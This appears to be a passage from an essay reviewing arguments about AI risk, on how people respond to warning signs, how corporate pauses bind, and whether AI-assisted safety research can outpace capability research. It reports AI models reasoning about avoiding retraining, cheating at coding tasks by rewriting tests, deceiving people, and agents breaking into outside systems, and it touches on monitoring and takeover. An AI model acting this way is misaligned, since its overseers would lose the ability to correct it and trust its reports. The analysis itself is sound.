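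Pinker also dislikes treating safety as a separate job. A company doesn't employ one team to make a bicycle tyre and another to stop it from bursting, because a tyre that bursts is a bad tyre. He thinks people will discover the real problems as they build particular systems and see the harm they do, and that many of these harms can't be anticipated. People have made most technologies safe this way, which is a good reason to test AI systems carefully in limited use. But this approach doesn't help with a harm that nobody would survive to see, and Pinker avoids that difficulty only by dismissing such scenarios as preposterous.

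### What people do with warnings

Some AI failures have been easy to learn from. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage, and sent jealous, angry messages when that failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think its developers hadn't expected such long conversations. By September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and Collier reported that openly hostile behaviour like Sydney's was extremely rare.

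Other warnings have had less effect. As early as 2024, AI models found evidence of a plan to retrain them with different goals and produced reasoning about how to avoid it. A commenter answering Collier quotes the book's remark that the industry didn't shut down then. He adds that later models have cheated at programming tasks by rewriting the tests. Harms thinks developers are seeing a steady trickle of such signs, but none blatant enough to make most developers change course.

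In terms of the earlier warning-and-fix model, this suggests that survivable warnings about AI are fairly likely, but that it is doubtful whether people will find an adequate fix and use it. Sydney was easy to correct because everyone could see the problem and tell when it was gone. Deception is harder to correct because training that removes every visible sign of it might produce either an honest model or one that deceives people more skilfully.

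A break-in by AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, is a more serious warning. If agents get into another organisation's systems and people stop them, correction has worked on that occasion, but how reassuring that is depends on how people found out. If the developer's own monitoring detected the break-in within minutes, the incident is evidence that the monitoring works. It is evidence that the monitoring doesn't work if the victim noticed first or the developer learned of it only weeks later, even if the damage was the same.

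The reason the incident ended also matters. If agents stop because they have finished their task or can't get any further, people learn little about agents that could keep going and had a reason to hide. Engineers can repair the weakness the agents used, but they can't infer that they would have time to do the same with a more capable system.

The most useful responses to a warning are often ones that bind everyone. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. Regulators then introduced new trading limits, including automatic halts. The self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results. Narayanan and Kapoor say that losing its licence was a big reason Cruise fell behind. In both cases the harm was limited, people could see what had caused it, and a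 regulator already had the power to act.

An AI company can respond faster on its own. It can pause training, hold back a product or let in outside evaluators. But it can reverse any of these decisions once concern fades or a competitor catches up. If four companies each promise to pause, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Their decisions wouldn't be fully independent, since each company is more likely to resume if another does. In the book's story, too, one company might stop to find a deeper solution while a less careful one continues.

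A temporary pause can still be valuable if people use it to make repairs or pass a law, but much less so if the company only improves its public relations and then resumes with the same methods.

### Using AI to correct AI

People might use AI to do much of the research that would make later AI safe. Kraus considers this perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Each generation of AI could help engineers align the next, and he finds it hard to rule out that some systems will be clever enough to have useful ideas but safe enough to work with. Cheap AI models could also monitor more capable ones for signs of trouble.

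Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help researchers understand what is happening inside a model. But they say that researchers could see a problem without being able to fix it, and that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. They also claim that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. This claim goes too far, because people can often find errors in a proposal they couldn't have written. But it does identify a real weakness. If every proposal that survives criticism came from a system that might be deceiving its users, they need another way to check those proposals.

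The same AI can also speed up the research that makes AI more powerful. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI has fully automated this research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. Suppose safety researchers need ten years at the present pace to solve alignment, while other researchers are six years away from a system that could take over:

| Speed of safety research | Speed of other AI research | Time until the dangerous system | Safety research done by then |
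|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | Present pace | 6 years | 6 years' worth |
| 4 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 18 months | 6 years' worth |
| 8 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 18 months | 12 years' worth |
| 4 times as fast | 8 times as fast | 9 months | 3 years' worth |

If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, safety researchers get no further than before, and everyone else has much less time. Parliaments would not pass laws four times as fast, and an accident investigation that takes a year would finish with only six months left. So AI speeds up correction as a whole only if it helps safety research considerably more than it helps the research that makes AI more powerful.

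There is some reason to fear the opposite. Researchers can usually measure whether a model has become better at mathematics or programming, and an AI can improve quickly when it gets clear feedback. It is much harder to measure whether a model would behave well if it had the chance to seize power. Companies also earn more from capable products than from cautious ones, though a product that ignores its instructions won't sell well.

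But people can influence the ratio. A company could give most of its AI labour to safety research for a year, or a government could require it to. MacAskill also mentions gaining extra time by using control measures, or even by making deals with AI systems whose goals are wrong. He leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now would help, because society would recognise the danger sooner and the later, more dangerous stage would be less abrupt. He says he often changes his mind about this, and the argument works only if people then use the time well.

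The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to avoid the problem by building what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without having goals of its own. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed the criticism that it might arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies are advancing so fast and matching them costs so much. Even a design that worked perfectly would not reduce the risk if those companies reached superintelligence first with their existing methods.
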